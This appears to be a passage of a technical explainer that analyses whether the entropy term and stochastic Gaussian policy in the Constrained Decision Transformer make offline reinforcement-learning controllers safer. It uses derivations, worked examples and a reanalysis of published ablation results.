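When $\lambda=0$ and $\sigma$ is the same for all inputs, the first term is constant and the second is the squared error times a fixed number. Squared-error training is therefore the same as fitting a Gaussian with one fixed variance, as Zheng and colleagues point out, and the deterministic Decision Transformer's output is the mean of that Gaussian.

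Now let the network choose $\sigma$. Suppose that for some input $o$ the recorded actions have average $m$ and variance $s^2$. (This is the *residual variance*, the variation that the input does not explain.) The average loss for that input is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{2}\ln\sigma^2+\frac{s^2+(m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The mean $\mu$ appears only in the squared difference, so the best choice is $\mu=m$, whatever the values of $\sigma$ and $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero then gives

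$$\sigma^2=\frac{s^2}{1-\lambda}\qquad(\lambda<1).$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the logarithm disappears and the loss keeps falling as $\sigma$ grows, so no finite $\sigma$ minimises it. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the loss falls without limit.

In the car example, suppose that the recorded drivers in some situation steered at 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that any command above 0.4 takes the car over the line. With $\lambda=0.5$, the mean stays at 0.2, but the variance doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 and the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.141. The chance of drawing an unsafe command therefore rises from 2 to 8 per cent.

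| Entropy weight λ | Best mean | Best standard deviation | Chance of a command above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.141 | 8% |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.316 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 1.000 | 42% |
| 1 or more | 0.2 | no finite optimum | approaches 50% |

Here the mean is safe, so the extra width only makes an unsafe command more likely. It would raise the chance of a safe command if the mean were above 0.4. Either way, a car that always executes its mean action behaves as if the entropy term were absent.

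The factor $1/(1-\lambda)$ is also the same for every input. An entropy weight of 0.5 doubles the variance both on an empty stretch of road and beside the boundary, so the term does not selectively increase the spread where it might help.

#### With an entropy floor

The Online Decision Transformer's version corrects values of $\lambda$ that are too high. If $\lambda$ starts at 1 or more, the Gaussian widens, its entropy rises above the floor, and the second update lowers $\lambda$. Zheng and colleagues did five runs on a simulated two-legged walker, starting $\lambda$ at values from 1 to 100. In all five, it settled at the same value between 0 and 1.

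An entropy floor of −1 per component corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.089 for a plain Gaussian. In the example above, the drivers' actions already have a standard deviation of 0.1, so if every situation were like that one, the floor would have no effect and $\lambda$ would fall to zero. Zheng and colleagues saw this in a run on Hopper, where entropy stayed above the floor throughout. If the drivers' standard deviation were only 0.05, $\lambda$ would settle at about 0.68, which is just enough to widen the Gaussian to 0.089.

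The floor and the fixed weight behave differently if the network overfits. Suppose it memorises its recordings so well that the residual standard deviation falls to 0.001. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5 raises this only to 0.0014, which is still almost deterministic. A floor would hold the spread at about 0.089 on average. A constant entropy weight below 1 therefore does little to stop an overfitted policy from becoming overconfident, because it only multiplies whatever spread is left.

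### What could move the mean after all

The derivation treats each input separately, as if the network could choose its mean and variance freely for each one. Real networks share most of their weights between the two outputs and between all inputs. Surprisingly, this alone does not change the result. Write the variance as $\sigma^2=v/(1-\lambda)$, and the loss becomes

$$L=(1-\lambda)\left[\tfrac12\ln v+\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2v}\right]+\text{constant}.$$

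The bracket is the ordinary Gaussian loss, without an entropy term, for a policy with variance $v$. For any $\lambda$ below 1, the best means are therefore the same with or without the entropy term, provided the network can multiply all its variances by the same number. This holds even for a small network that fits its data poorly. A final layer that outputs the logarithm of the variance can scale the variances this way by adjusting its constant term.

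However, making the policy Gaussian can itself move the mean. The loss divides each squared error by $\sigma^2$, so an error in a situation where $\sigma$ is 0.1 counts nine times as much as the same error where $\sigma$ is 0.3. A network that cannot fit every situation will therefore fit those with consistent actions more closely than it would under squared error. The entropy term leaves these relative weights unchanged. The switch to a Gaussian therefore probably matters more than the entropy term, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that removing the term made little difference to average cost.

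The entropy term can change the final mean through shared weights if training stops before it reaches an optimum. Liu and colleagues train for 100,000 updates, whether or not the network has settled. A wider Gaussian reduces each recorded action's gradient on the mean, by half if $\lambda$ is 0.5. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales its updates and so cancels much of any uniform reduction, but the entropy term also changes the order in which the shared layers learn features. The change might improve the mean, since a network that fits its data more slowly may overfit less, but nothing in the loss directs the change towards safe actions.

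Estimating the entropy from random draws, as PyTorch's *decision transformer* code does, adds no gradient with respect to the mean $\mu$. For a draw $a=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, $\mu$ cancels out of $-\log\pi(a|o)$, leaving $\ln\sigma+\varepsilon^2/2$ plus a constant.

#### Limits on the variance

Programmers often limit the Gaussian's standard deviation to keep training stable. OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, keeps the logarithm of the standard deviation between −20 and 2 in its soft actor-critic code. CleanRL's *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)* documentation gives a range of −5 to 2. Under either range, an entropy weight of 1 or more would widen the Gaussian until its standard deviation reached the upper limit of about 7.4. For a steering command between −1 and 1 with a mean near zero, only about 11 per cent of draws would fall inside the range. If the program clipped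 the rest to the nearest limit, the car would steer fully left or fully right almost nine times out of ten.

Such a limit doesn't change the best mean for any single input. But it can shift the means of a network that cannot fit everything, because the variances at the limit no longer grow in proportion to the others, which changes the relative weights.

#### Squashing

The clearest exception arises when the program forces actions into a fixed range. Haarnoja and colleagues draw a number $u$ from a Gaussian and execute $\tanh(u)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. Near the ends of the range, different values of $u$ give almost the same action. A policy centred there therefore has lower entropy than one centred on zero with the same Gaussian width, so the entropy term depends on the mean.

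If an imitating policy used this construction, the best centre would be

$$\mu=m-2\lambda\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh(u)],$$

where $m$ is the average recorded action after undoing the squashing. The correction always pulls the centre towards the middle of the range. For example, take sharp recorded turns centred on 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 before squashing. An entropy weight of 0.5 moves the centre to about 0.75.

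A slightly gentler turn may be safer on a straight avenue, but it is more dangerous if the car needs the sharp turn to stay inside the line. The pull depends on where the actuator's range is centred and has no connection with the constraint. Liu and colleagues define their policy as a plain Gaussian, so this effect does not arise.

#### Inputs outside the dataset

Training computes both parts of the loss only on recorded and relabelled inputs, so the formula for the best variance applies only to those inputs. When the car reaches an unfamiliar state, the network extrapolates the variance just as it extrapolates the mean. The variance may be larger there, but the entropy term does not guarantee this, and the network can output a narrow distribution around a dangerous action.

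## When does drawing the action at random lower the expected cost?

The entropy term on its own leaves the best mean unchanged, so most of any safety benefit has to come from the random draw. In the Constrained Decision Transformer paper, Liu and colleagues found that costs rose when they made the policy deterministic. In an appendix, they offer a conjecture about how a random draw could help.

### The three-action example

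Liu and colleagues consider a single state with three possible actions:

| Action | Reward | True cost | In the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| $a_2$ | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| $a_3$ | 3 | 10 | No |

The reward rises from $a_1$ to $a_2$ and both actions have zero cost, so a learner may wrongly extrapolate that $a_3$ is the most rewarding action and safe. A deterministic policy then takes $a_3$ every time and incurs a cost of 10. A stochastic policy that picks each action with probability proportional to its reward takes $a_3$ half the time, so its expected cost is 5.

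The reduction in expected cost depends on the rule for setting the probabilities. If they are proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, as in an entropy-regularised policy that maximises reward, the expected cost is 6.7 at a temperature $\alpha$ of 1 and 9.8 at 0.25.

The Constrained Decision Transformer follows neither rule, because it imitates recorded actions. Suppose the recordings contain $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally often. A policy trained only to fit them would never take $a_3$, so its expected cost would be zero with or without sampling. An entropy weight of 0.5 would raise the probability of $a_3$ from zero to about 5.7 per cent, and the expected cost to 0.57. The example applies only if something makes the network prefer $a_3$. A target reward of 3 could do this, because it is an input that no recording matches.

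### The break-even point

Let $a^*$ be the preferred action, which the deterministic policy always takes, and let $\pi(a^*)$ be its probability under the stochastic policy. Let $\bar c$ be the average cost of the other actions, weighted by how often the stochastic policy draws them. Sampling then saves

$$c(a^*)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[c(a)]=\big(1-\pi(a^*)\big)\big(c(a^*)-\bar c\big).$$

Sampling lowers the expected cost only if the preferred action costs more than the policy's average action. In the example, the reduction is half of 10, or 5. The formula doesn't depend on whether the preferred action is out-of-distribution. Sampling raises the expected cost if the preferred action is harmless and any of the alternatives is costly.

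The result reverses if the costs stay the same but the learner estimates the rewards as 1, 3 and 2. The deterministic policy then takes $a_2$ and incurs no cost. A third of the time, the stochastic policy takes $a_3$, the dangerous action, which is still missing from the data. Its expected cost is therefore 3.33.

A real controller will meet states of both kinds. If it wrongly prefers $a_3$ in a fraction $p$ of them and correctly prefers $a_2$ in the rest, sampling has the lower expected cost when

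$$10p>5p+3.33(1-p),$$

which means that $p$ must exceed 40 per cent.

That figure depends on the invented probabilities, but there is a general rule. Suppose the alternatives are all safe wherever the preferred action is unsafe, and that where the preferred action is safe, a share $f$ of the probability on the alternatives falls on unsafe ones. If all unsafe actions cost the same and $\pi(a^*)$ is the same everywhere, sampling has the lower expected cost when $p$, the probability that the preferred action is unsafe, exceeds $f/(1+f)$. In the example, $f$ is two thirds.

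| Share of the alternatives that is unsafe when the preferred action is safe | Sampling wins if the preferred action is unsafe in more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% of states |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 67% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% |

The total probability on the alternatives cancels out of this condition. If an entropy bonus shifts probability from the preferred action to the others in fixed proportions, it makes the gain or loss larger but can't turn a loss into a gain. Whether drawing at random helps depends on which actions get the remaining probability, and Liu and colleagues' example puts all of it on safe ones.

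We should expect a competent controller's preferred action to be safer than its alternatives in most states. Drawing the action at random is more likely to lower the expected cost when the controller maximises an estimated value, because maximisation favours actions whose value is overestimated. A controller trained by imitation is less likely to prefer unusually bad actions.

Published comparisons have had mixed results. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tested a stochastic and a deterministic version of one offline safety method. The stochastic version did better on two suites of simulated robot tasks, SafetyGym and Bullet-SafetyGym, and the deterministic version did better in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The paper notes that the physics is random in the robot suites and deterministic in MetaDrive, but they also differ in many other ways.

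*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) reports a case like the reversed example. An imitation policy had a perfect score on measures of its worst outcomes when it always took its most probable action. When it sampled its actions instead, it lost that score and its results closely matched those of the pretrained controller. The paper concludes that the apparent safety came largely from how the policy chose its actions at test time.

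### A Gaussian centred on an unsafe action

Liu and colleagues also illustrate their argument for continuous commands with a sketch of a predicted cost curve that is accurate for recorded actions and wrong beyond them. In this example, a deterministic policy that minimises the predicted cost always outputs an action outside the data. A Gaussian policy centred near the same action still assigns some probability to the recorded, safe actions.

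The probability that a Gaussian policy draws a safe command depends on its width. Suppose that any steering command above 0.4 takes the car over the line, and that the policy's mean is 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.1, 16 per cent of draws are safe, and with 0.5, 42 per cent are. The share can't reach half, because the safe commands all lie on one side of the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the 0.4 threshold is five standard deviations below the mean and only about 3 draws in 10 million are safe, so a narrow Gaussian with a bad mean is effectively deterministic.

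The same width also applies where the mean is good. Suppose the mean is slightly too high, at 0.45, in 10 per cent of situations and is 0.2 in the rest.

| Standard deviation | Unsafe draws when the mean is 0.45 | Unsafe draws when the mean is 0.2 | Unsafe draws overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deterministic) | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 84% | under 0.01% | 8.4% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 16% | 20% |
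| 0.5 | 54% | 34% | 36% |

A little noise helps here because the unsafe means are only just past the safety boundary, while the safe ones are well within it. More noise does much more harm than good. Unlike in the discrete case, the spread affects the break-even point, because a wider Gaussian extends further into the unsafe commands. With a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling is better than using the mean if the mean is unsafe in more than 7 per cent of situations. With a standard deviation of 0.2, that threshold rises to 28 per cent.

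In a much less favourable case, with the bad means at 0.6, the good ones at 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling lowers the expected cost only if the mean is unsafe in more than 93 per cent of situations. The conjecture therefore holds only if errors are small, safety margins are wide and the spread stays small compared with those margins, but an entropy bonus increases the spread.

### Escaping a repeated mistake

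Random draws are easier to justify when a controller faces the same situation many times. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) tested a game in which a program sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned a deterministic policy. If its first guess for a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess for the rest of the episode. Two variants matched it in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels in order of likelihood.

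Suppose one label has a 90 per cent chance of being right, another has a 10 per cent chance, and the program has 200 guesses. The deterministic policy makes 20 wrong guesses on average, because in a tenth of cases it is wrong every time. Ghosh and colleagues derive the best policy without memory, which picks each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here it picks the two labels with probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent and makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average. A policy that remembers its mistake and switches labels averages 0.1.

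*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to offline training. In its example, a controller must leave a room with four doors, and a picture indicates which one is unlocked. A fixed policy that misreads the picture tries the same locked door forever. The paper describes its analysis as an after-the-fact justification for stochastic policies and stochastic regularisation in offline learning.

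This supports the conjecture better than the three-action example does, because the benefit doesn't require the preferred action to be wrong in a large share of situations. But both papers are about reward, and their examples share two features that many safety problems lack: a wrong guess does little damage and lets the controller try again, and one right guess solves the problem.

If the first wrong choice causes a crash, the controller gets no second attempt. With the same two labels, the deterministic policy crashes in 10 per cent of cases, while the policy that draws at random with probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent crashes in 30 per cent.

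Sampling also does little against an error that builds up at every step, because the independent noise it adds largely averages out. Suppose a biased mean moves the car 5 centimetres towards a boundary at each step, regardless of the car's position, and the draws add independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. After 100 steps the car has moved 5 metres on average, with a standard deviation of only 1 metre. If the boundary was 3 metres away, the car has about a 98 per cent chance of being beyond it.

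The Constrained Decision Transformer's input includes recent steps and the remaining cost target, so the input changes after a violation even if the car's state does not. A deterministic version could therefore change its action too, but it learns to do so from imitation only if the recorded drivers did.

The argument also does not justify an entropy bonus that ignores what the controller is unsure about. Ghosh and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that such regularisation can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. A good maze-solver, for instance, might act deterministically in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random in unfamiliar ones, but a constant entropy weight rewards randomness equally in both.

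### Why independent draws cannot give a guarantee

Independent draws can end a run of bad actions, but they also give every step a new chance of a violation. Over an episode of 200 steps, the risk accumulates as follows:

| Chance of a violation per step | Expected cost of the episode | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 5% | 10 | 99.996% |

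The last row exactly meets Liu and colleagues' default threshold of 10, yet almost no episode is free of violations.

Sampling can lower the expected cost while making violations more common. In the three-action example, suppose that the controller makes ten decisions per episode. In half of the episodes it wrongly prefers $a_3$ throughout, and in the other half it correctly prefers $a_2$ throughout. Sampling cuts the expected cost per decision from 5 to 4.17, but it raises the share of episodes with at least one unsafe action from 50 to 99 per cent. If one unsafe action is enough to wreck the machine, the deterministic policy is far better.

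*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much the damage can vary in a small problem where each move left brings one unit of reward and one of damage. A policy that moves left exactly five times always takes 5 units of damage, but one that meets an average limit of 5 by moving left with probability 5/6 at each step takes more than 5 units in a third of its episodes.

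Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, express a hard constraint by requiring the product of the probabilities of staying safe at each step to be 1. An unrestricted Gaussian policy cannot meet this requirement if any range of commands is unsafe, because its tails give every range some probability.

A probabilistic limit is less strict. The chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances at each step, even when the steps are not independent. Keeping the risk below 0.025 per cent at each step therefore keeps it below 5 per cent over 200 steps. For a Gaussian with a limit on one side, the mean must then be about 3.5 standard deviations from the limit. If the mean is 0.2 and the limit is 0.4, the standard deviation has to be below about 0.058. The entropy floor in the Online Decision Transformer corresponds to a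 standard deviation of 0.089, which would be too wide here.

Guarantees for stochastic policies do exist, but they come from limits on how far a policy may depart from one that has proved safe. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, start with a base policy and test it in many trial runs. If 1,000 runs produce no violation, the chance of a violation in a new run is at most 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. They then prove that if a new policy never makes any action more than $\rho$ times as likely as the base policy does, its chance of a violation over $T$ steps is at most

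$$\epsilon_{\text{base}}\,\rho^{T},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$ is the limit on the base policy's risk. With $\rho=1.01$ and 200 steps, the limit rises from 0.3 to 2.2 per cent. With $\rho=1.05$ it rises about 17,000-fold and so guarantees nothing. Cloete and colleagues accordingly recommend the bound for short episodes.

An entropy bonus does not limit this ratio. If it widens a safe Gaussian even slightly, actions far out in the tails become arbitrarily many times more likely than before, so no finite $\rho$ bounds the ratio. Replacing the Gaussian with its mean action doesn't satisfy the condition either, because all the probability then falls on a single action that had probability zero under the Gaussian. In the three-action example, a policy whose action probabilities were capped at any fixed multiple of the recorded frequencies could never take $a_3$, and its cost would be 0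 instead of 5.

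## What happened when the stochastic policy and the entropy term were removed?

Liu and colleagues ran an *ablation* on the Constrained Decision Transformer, retraining it with one component removed at a time to find out which parts keep it safe. They used five simulated tasks. In the three Run tasks, a car, a drone and a four-legged robot ("Ant") must move quickly between two boundaries. In the two Circle tasks, a car and a drone must follow a circle while staying inside a safe region narrower than the circle. Each result averages three training runs with different random seeds and 20 test episodes per run, at a cost threshold of 10.

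The table gives normalised costs, with rewards in brackets. A cost above 1 is unsafe. A reward of 0 matches the worst recorded run on the task, and 100 matches the best.

| Task | Full method | Without the entropy term | Deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.83 (89.76) | 0.64 (87.47) | 1.42 (94.21) |
| Car-Circle | 0.85 (89.53) | 1.07 (89.94) | 1.43 (89.53) |
| Car-Run | 0.45 (99.00) | 0.44 (98.92) | 17.53 (101.52) |
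| Drone-Circle | 0.88 (73.01) | 0.97 (73.76) | 1.00 (76.40) |
| Drone-Run | 0.58 (63.64) | 0.60 (62.29) | 1.36 (68.44) |
| Average | 0.72 (82.99) | 0.74 (82.48) | 4.55 (86.02) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the stochastic policy is necessary and that the entropy term helps slightly. There is some support for the first conclusion, although the average makes the effect look larger than it usually is. There is very little support for the conclusion about the entropy term.

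### One task dominates the average

Car-Run, the avenue task, accounts for 89 per cent of the gap in average cost between the deterministic version, at 4.55, and the full method. On the other four tasks, the deterministic version averages 1.30 and the full method 0.79, so the usual increase is about two thirds, compared with sixfold in the overall average.

The direction is at least consistent, as the deterministic version had the higher cost on all five tasks. This would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if each version were equally likely to have the higher cost on each task. The deterministic version's cost exceeded the threshold on four tasks and equalled it on the fifth.

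On Car-Run, a normalised cost of 17.53 means about 175 violations in an episode of 200 steps, so the car broke a rule in 88 per cent of them. One unlucky training run can't explain this. Liu and colleagues record each step as either a violation or not, so the normalised cost cannot exceed 20. For three runs to average 17.53, even the best must have had a cost of at least 12.6.

The car also earned more reward than any recorded run. Reward on this task comes mainly from speed, so the car was probably speeding for most of the episode, in a way no recorded driver had. This is the best evidence in the ablation that a deterministic policy went outside the recorded data and broke its constraints as a result.

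But in the recordings, speeding earned the car very little extra reward. The gap between the best run within the cost limit and the best run at or above it was only 0.5 per cent of the highest recorded reward, compared with 28 per cent on Drone-Run. Liu and colleagues describe Car-Run as an easy task. When they trained an ordinary imitator on all the car's recordings, without targets for reward and cost, its normalised cost was 0.01.

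The failure may therefore be related to how the deterministic network responds to its targets. By the end of an average deterministic episode, the remaining cost target would be about −165, but the target is never negative in the recorded runs. A few early violations could have pushed the target into this unfamiliar range and left the car unable to recover. This can't be the whole explanation, because the deterministic version also used up its cost budget on the other tasks but averaged no more than about 14 violations there.

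*Safe-CDT* (2026) also attributes violations to the targets, in a different setting. It argues that Constrained Decision Transformers fail in new environments because their targets stay fixed when conditions change, and it proposes a schedule that adapts them.

### With and without relabelling

The same experiments allow a second comparison of stochastic and deterministic policies. Liu and colleagues tested a stochastic version that does not relabel impossible targets, and an ordinary Decision Transformer with a cost target added, which has neither relabelling nor a stochastic policy. The next table gives the average normalised cost on the four tasks other than Car-Run, with the Car-Run cost in brackets.

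| | Stochastic policy with entropy term | Deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|
| With relabelling | 0.79 (0.45) | 1.30 (17.53) |
| Without relabelling | 1.45 (1.89) | 2.57 (11.83) |

The deterministic policy fails badly on Car-Run in both rows. The two controllers were trained separately, so the failure is unlikely to be a fluke of one experiment. On the other four tasks, removing relabelling does slightly more harm than making the policy deterministic, and making both changes does the most harm.

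The deterministic policy had a higher cost than the stochastic policy in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Ant-Run without relabelling, where the deterministic policy's cost was 1.32 and the stochastic policy's was 1.53, both of which are unsafe. Without relabelling, the stochastic policy with an entropy term exceeded the threshold on every task, so it wasn't enough by itself.

The deterministic version with relabelling also earned more reward than the full method on four tasks, and the same reward on Car-Circle. It may simply have given more weight to the reward target and less to the cost target. If so, a designer who set the target cost to 6 instead of 10 might get a safe controller with about the same reward as the full method.

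The ablation gives only one combination of reward and cost for each version of the controller on each task, so it can't show whether the deterministic version makes a worse trade-off or just gets more reward at a higher cost. The clearest case of a worse trade-off is Car-Circle, where both versions earned a reward of 89.53 but the deterministic one had a cost of 1.43, compared with 0.85 for the full method.

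### An entropy effect smaller than the noise

The entropy term lowered the cost on three tasks and raised it on two. Car-Circle was the only task on which it changed whether the policy was safe, lowering the cost from 1.07 to 0.85. On Ant-Run, it raised the cost by almost as much, from 0.64 to 0.83.

The entropy term changed the cost by an average of −0.026 across the five tasks. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.16. The data are therefore compatible with a modest benefit, a modest harm or no effect.

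Liu and colleagues give no standard deviations for the ablation, but their 2024 benchmark allows a rough estimate of the noise. They trained the full method again and report a cost of 0.95 on Car-Circle, with a standard deviation of 0.61 across episodes. Those episodes cover three cost thresholds, so they match the ablation only roughly. With 60 episodes per version, the standard error of a difference between two versions would be about 0.11 if all episodes were independent, and about 0.50 if the variation came entirely from differences between the three training runs. The entropy term's effect on Car-Circle, 0.22, is two standard errors in the first case and less than half of one in the second.

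Comparing two attempts at training the same method is a more direct check. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer with its designers' code and recommended settings. They averaged over three cost thresholds, as the 2024 benchmark did, but used five training runs instead of three.

| Task | Change in cost from the entropy term, 2023 | Full method, 2024 | Full method, 2026 | Difference between the last two |
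|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | +0.19 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Car-Circle | −0.22 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Car-Run | +0.01 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Drone-Circle | −0.09 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | −0.02 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The average absolute change in cost was 0.24 from repeating the experiment and 0.11 from the entropy term. Some of the difference between the two repetitions may come from details of the set-up rather than chance, but those details would also affect a small ablation.

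The mislabelling tests in the 2023 paper provide similar evidence for Drone-Run. As the share of bad labels grew, the costs with one of the two remedies were 0.78, 0.43, 0.31, 0.68 and 0.86. They don't rise steadily, so much of the variation is probably noise. This variation is far larger than the 0.02 by which the entropy term changed the cost on this task.

The ablation also tests only one entropy weight, of unstated size, so it can't show how a larger one would affect safety.

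The effect of the deterministic policy is easier to distinguish from this noise. On the four tasks other than Car-Run, its cost was higher than the full method's by 0.59, 0.58, 0.12 and 0.78. Any one of these differences could be partly chance, but all four are in the same direction. On Car-Run the gap was 17, far larger than any difference retraining produced.

### What else differed between the two policies

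A deterministic policy has no spread to reward, so the deterministic version also lacks the entropy term. It is fairer to compare it with the stochastic version trained without that term. In that comparison, the Car-Run result is unchanged and the average gap on the other four tasks falls slightly, from 0.52 to 0.48. On Drone-Circle the gap almost disappears, with costs of 1.00 and 0.97.

The training loss differs too. A deterministic Decision Transformer normally trains on squared error, whereas the stochastic version also learns its variance, which changes how much each recorded action affects training. The two networks can therefore learn different mean actions from the same data, and one may be safer even if neither samples its actions.

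The Car-Run figures suggest that the stochastic car's mean actions differed from the deterministic car's. If the stochastic car had only added random noise to the same mean actions, then with a limit on one side, fewer than half of the draws around an unsafe mean would have been safe. As a rough estimate, the noise could have cut violations from 88 per cent of steps to 44 per cent at best. In fact, the stochastic car broke a rule on only about 2 per cent of steps.

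This estimate assumes that each violation depends only on the current command, but a randomly drawn command also changes the states the car visits next. So either the stochastic network learned better mean actions, or an occasional different command early in the episode kept the car out of situations in which its mean action was unsafe. Liu and colleagues' three-action example illustrates neither explanation, because it concerns a single decision in which both policies prefer the same bad action.

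It is also unconfirmed whether the published results came from randomly drawn actions. In the paper's pseudocode, the controller draws each action from its Gaussian during testing. Liu and colleagues released their method in a software library called OSRL, whose documentation explains how to run 20 test episodes but does not state whether the controller draws its actions or takes the mean. If the code takes the mean, the lower costs must come entirely from training, not from random draws during testing.

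A small experiment could separate the two explanations. OSRL provides trained controllers for all its datasets, so anyone could run the same stochastic controller twice, once with random draws and once with its mean action. Any difference in cost would come from sampling alone. Comparing the mean-action results with those of a network trained on squared error would show the effect of the loss.

The choice of training settings may also have biased the comparison. Liu and colleagues used one fixed set for their method on all tasks. If they chose those settings to suit the full method, the deterministic version was at a disadvantage. A deterministic network may need a different learning rate, for example, because squared error produces gradients of a different size.

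### Later experiments

The main results of the 2024 benchmark include only the full version of the Constrained Decision Transformer. The benchmark would have been a natural place to repeat the ablation, because it covers 38 tasks instead of five.

Bai and colleagues ran an ablation on a successor to the method, but they tested components other than the stochastic policy and the entropy term. Their controller also has a Gaussian policy. They added a weighting that favours recorded runs with high reward and low cost, a learned estimate of future reward, and a penalty on estimated future cost. They removed these additions one at a time on three tasks in which a simulated robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit.

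| Task | Cost with the penalty | Cost without the penalty | Reward with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Hopper | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Walker | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The penalty lowered the cost on all three tasks and left the reward unchanged to two decimal places. Three tasks are very few, and the controller was within its limit even without the penalty. Still, this is roughly the pattern one would hope for from a component that improves safety, and the entropy term did not produce it in the 2023 ablation.

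Bai and colleagues write the original method's loss without an entropy term, and their own objective has none. Their controller had an average cost of 0.53 on the five tasks from the 2023 ablation and stayed below 1 on each. A stochastic controller can therefore be safe on these tasks without an explicit entropy bonus. The result doesn't show whether the bonus would have helped, because their method differs from the original in several other ways.

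Their theoretical analysis gives a reason why a stochastic policy might help even without an entropy bonus. Suppose a network had unlimited data and could represent any distribution. Trained to predict recorded actions from the state $s$ and the targets $F$, it would learn

$$\pi(a|s)=\pi_\beta(a|s)\,\frac{P_\beta(F\,|\,s,a)}{P_\beta(F\,|\,s)},$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $P_\beta(F|s)$ is the probability that a recorded run from $s$ achieves exactly the target reward and cost. The fraction raises the probability of actions that make the targets more likely. Any action that the behaviour policy never takes has probability zero.

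If the physics is deterministic and some recorded runs achieve the targets exactly, a controller that samples its actions from this distribution will achieve them every time. The distribution's mean action may fail to achieve them, as the example of the post in the avenue showed. An entropy bonus would move the policy away from this ideal distribution by spreading probability onto actions that do not lead to the targets.

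This fits the ablation, where removing the stochastic policy had a clear effect and removing the entropy term had no clear effect. However, the Constrained Decision Transformer uses a single Gaussian rather than an arbitrary distribution, and it learns from limited data.

The ideal policy's advantage also fades quickly when the physics is random. Bai and colleagues bound the mismatch between targets and results by a constant times

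$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\right)H^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance at each step that the outcome differs from the predictable one, $\alpha_F$ is the smallest probability, over starting states, that a recorded run meets the targets, and $H$ is the number of steps. (For cost, their inequality covers only results below the target, but the same argument appears to work in the other direction.) With 200 steps, a one in ten thousand chance of a deviation and targets that a tenth of recorded runs meet, the expression is 48, nearly five times the cost threshold of 10 even before multiplying by the constant.

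*Beyond Hard Constraints* provides the closest later test of the policy type itself. It compared stochastic and deterministic policies using a different offline method, with mixed results. The stochastic version did better on two suites, one of which includes the tasks in Liu and colleagues' ablation.

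## Does training with entropy keep a controller away from its constraints?

In the Constrained Decision Transformer, the entropy term is traded off only against the fit to recorded actions, and it doesn't change the best mean action. Entropy has more influence when a controller learns by trial and error to maximise reward and entropy together. Because entropy in later states also counts, the controller benefits from moving towards states where it can act at random without losing much reward. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) argue in *Viability of Future Actions* that this steers the controller away from its constraints. This is the strongest argument for entropy as a safety measure, and it concerns the final policy, whereas the usual argument for entropy concerns exploration during training.

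### Entropy runs short near a constraint

If $n(s)$ actions are viable in state $s$, a policy that takes only viable actions has an entropy of at most $\ln n(s)$, which it reaches by choosing evenly among them. With four viable actions the limit is 1.386, and with three it is 1.099. For a continuous command, the limit is the logarithm of the width of the viable range. A steering command between −1 and 1 can have an entropy of at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If only commands below 0.4 are viable for a car beside the boundary line, the limit falls to $\ln 1.4$, or 0.34.

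Massiani and colleagues reason that a controller with a bonus for future entropy will tend to avoid states with few viable actions. It won't avoid them completely, because ruling out every action that leads towards such a state would reduce its entropy now.

Suppose a controller has to choose between two roads. On the clifftop road, three actions are viable at each of the next ten steps. On the inland road, four are. Every viable action leads onward along the same road, and the roads then meet. With a discount factor of 0.95, the inland road offers $\ln(4/3)\times(0.95+0.95^2+\dots+0.95^{10})=2.19$ more entropy. The best policy gives each road a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ now includes the later entropy bonuses. If the rewards are equal, it takes the inland road 90 per cent of the time at any temperature. If the clifftop road earns 4 more units of discounted reward,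 the temperature decides:

| Temperature α | Chance of taking the inland road |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 55% |
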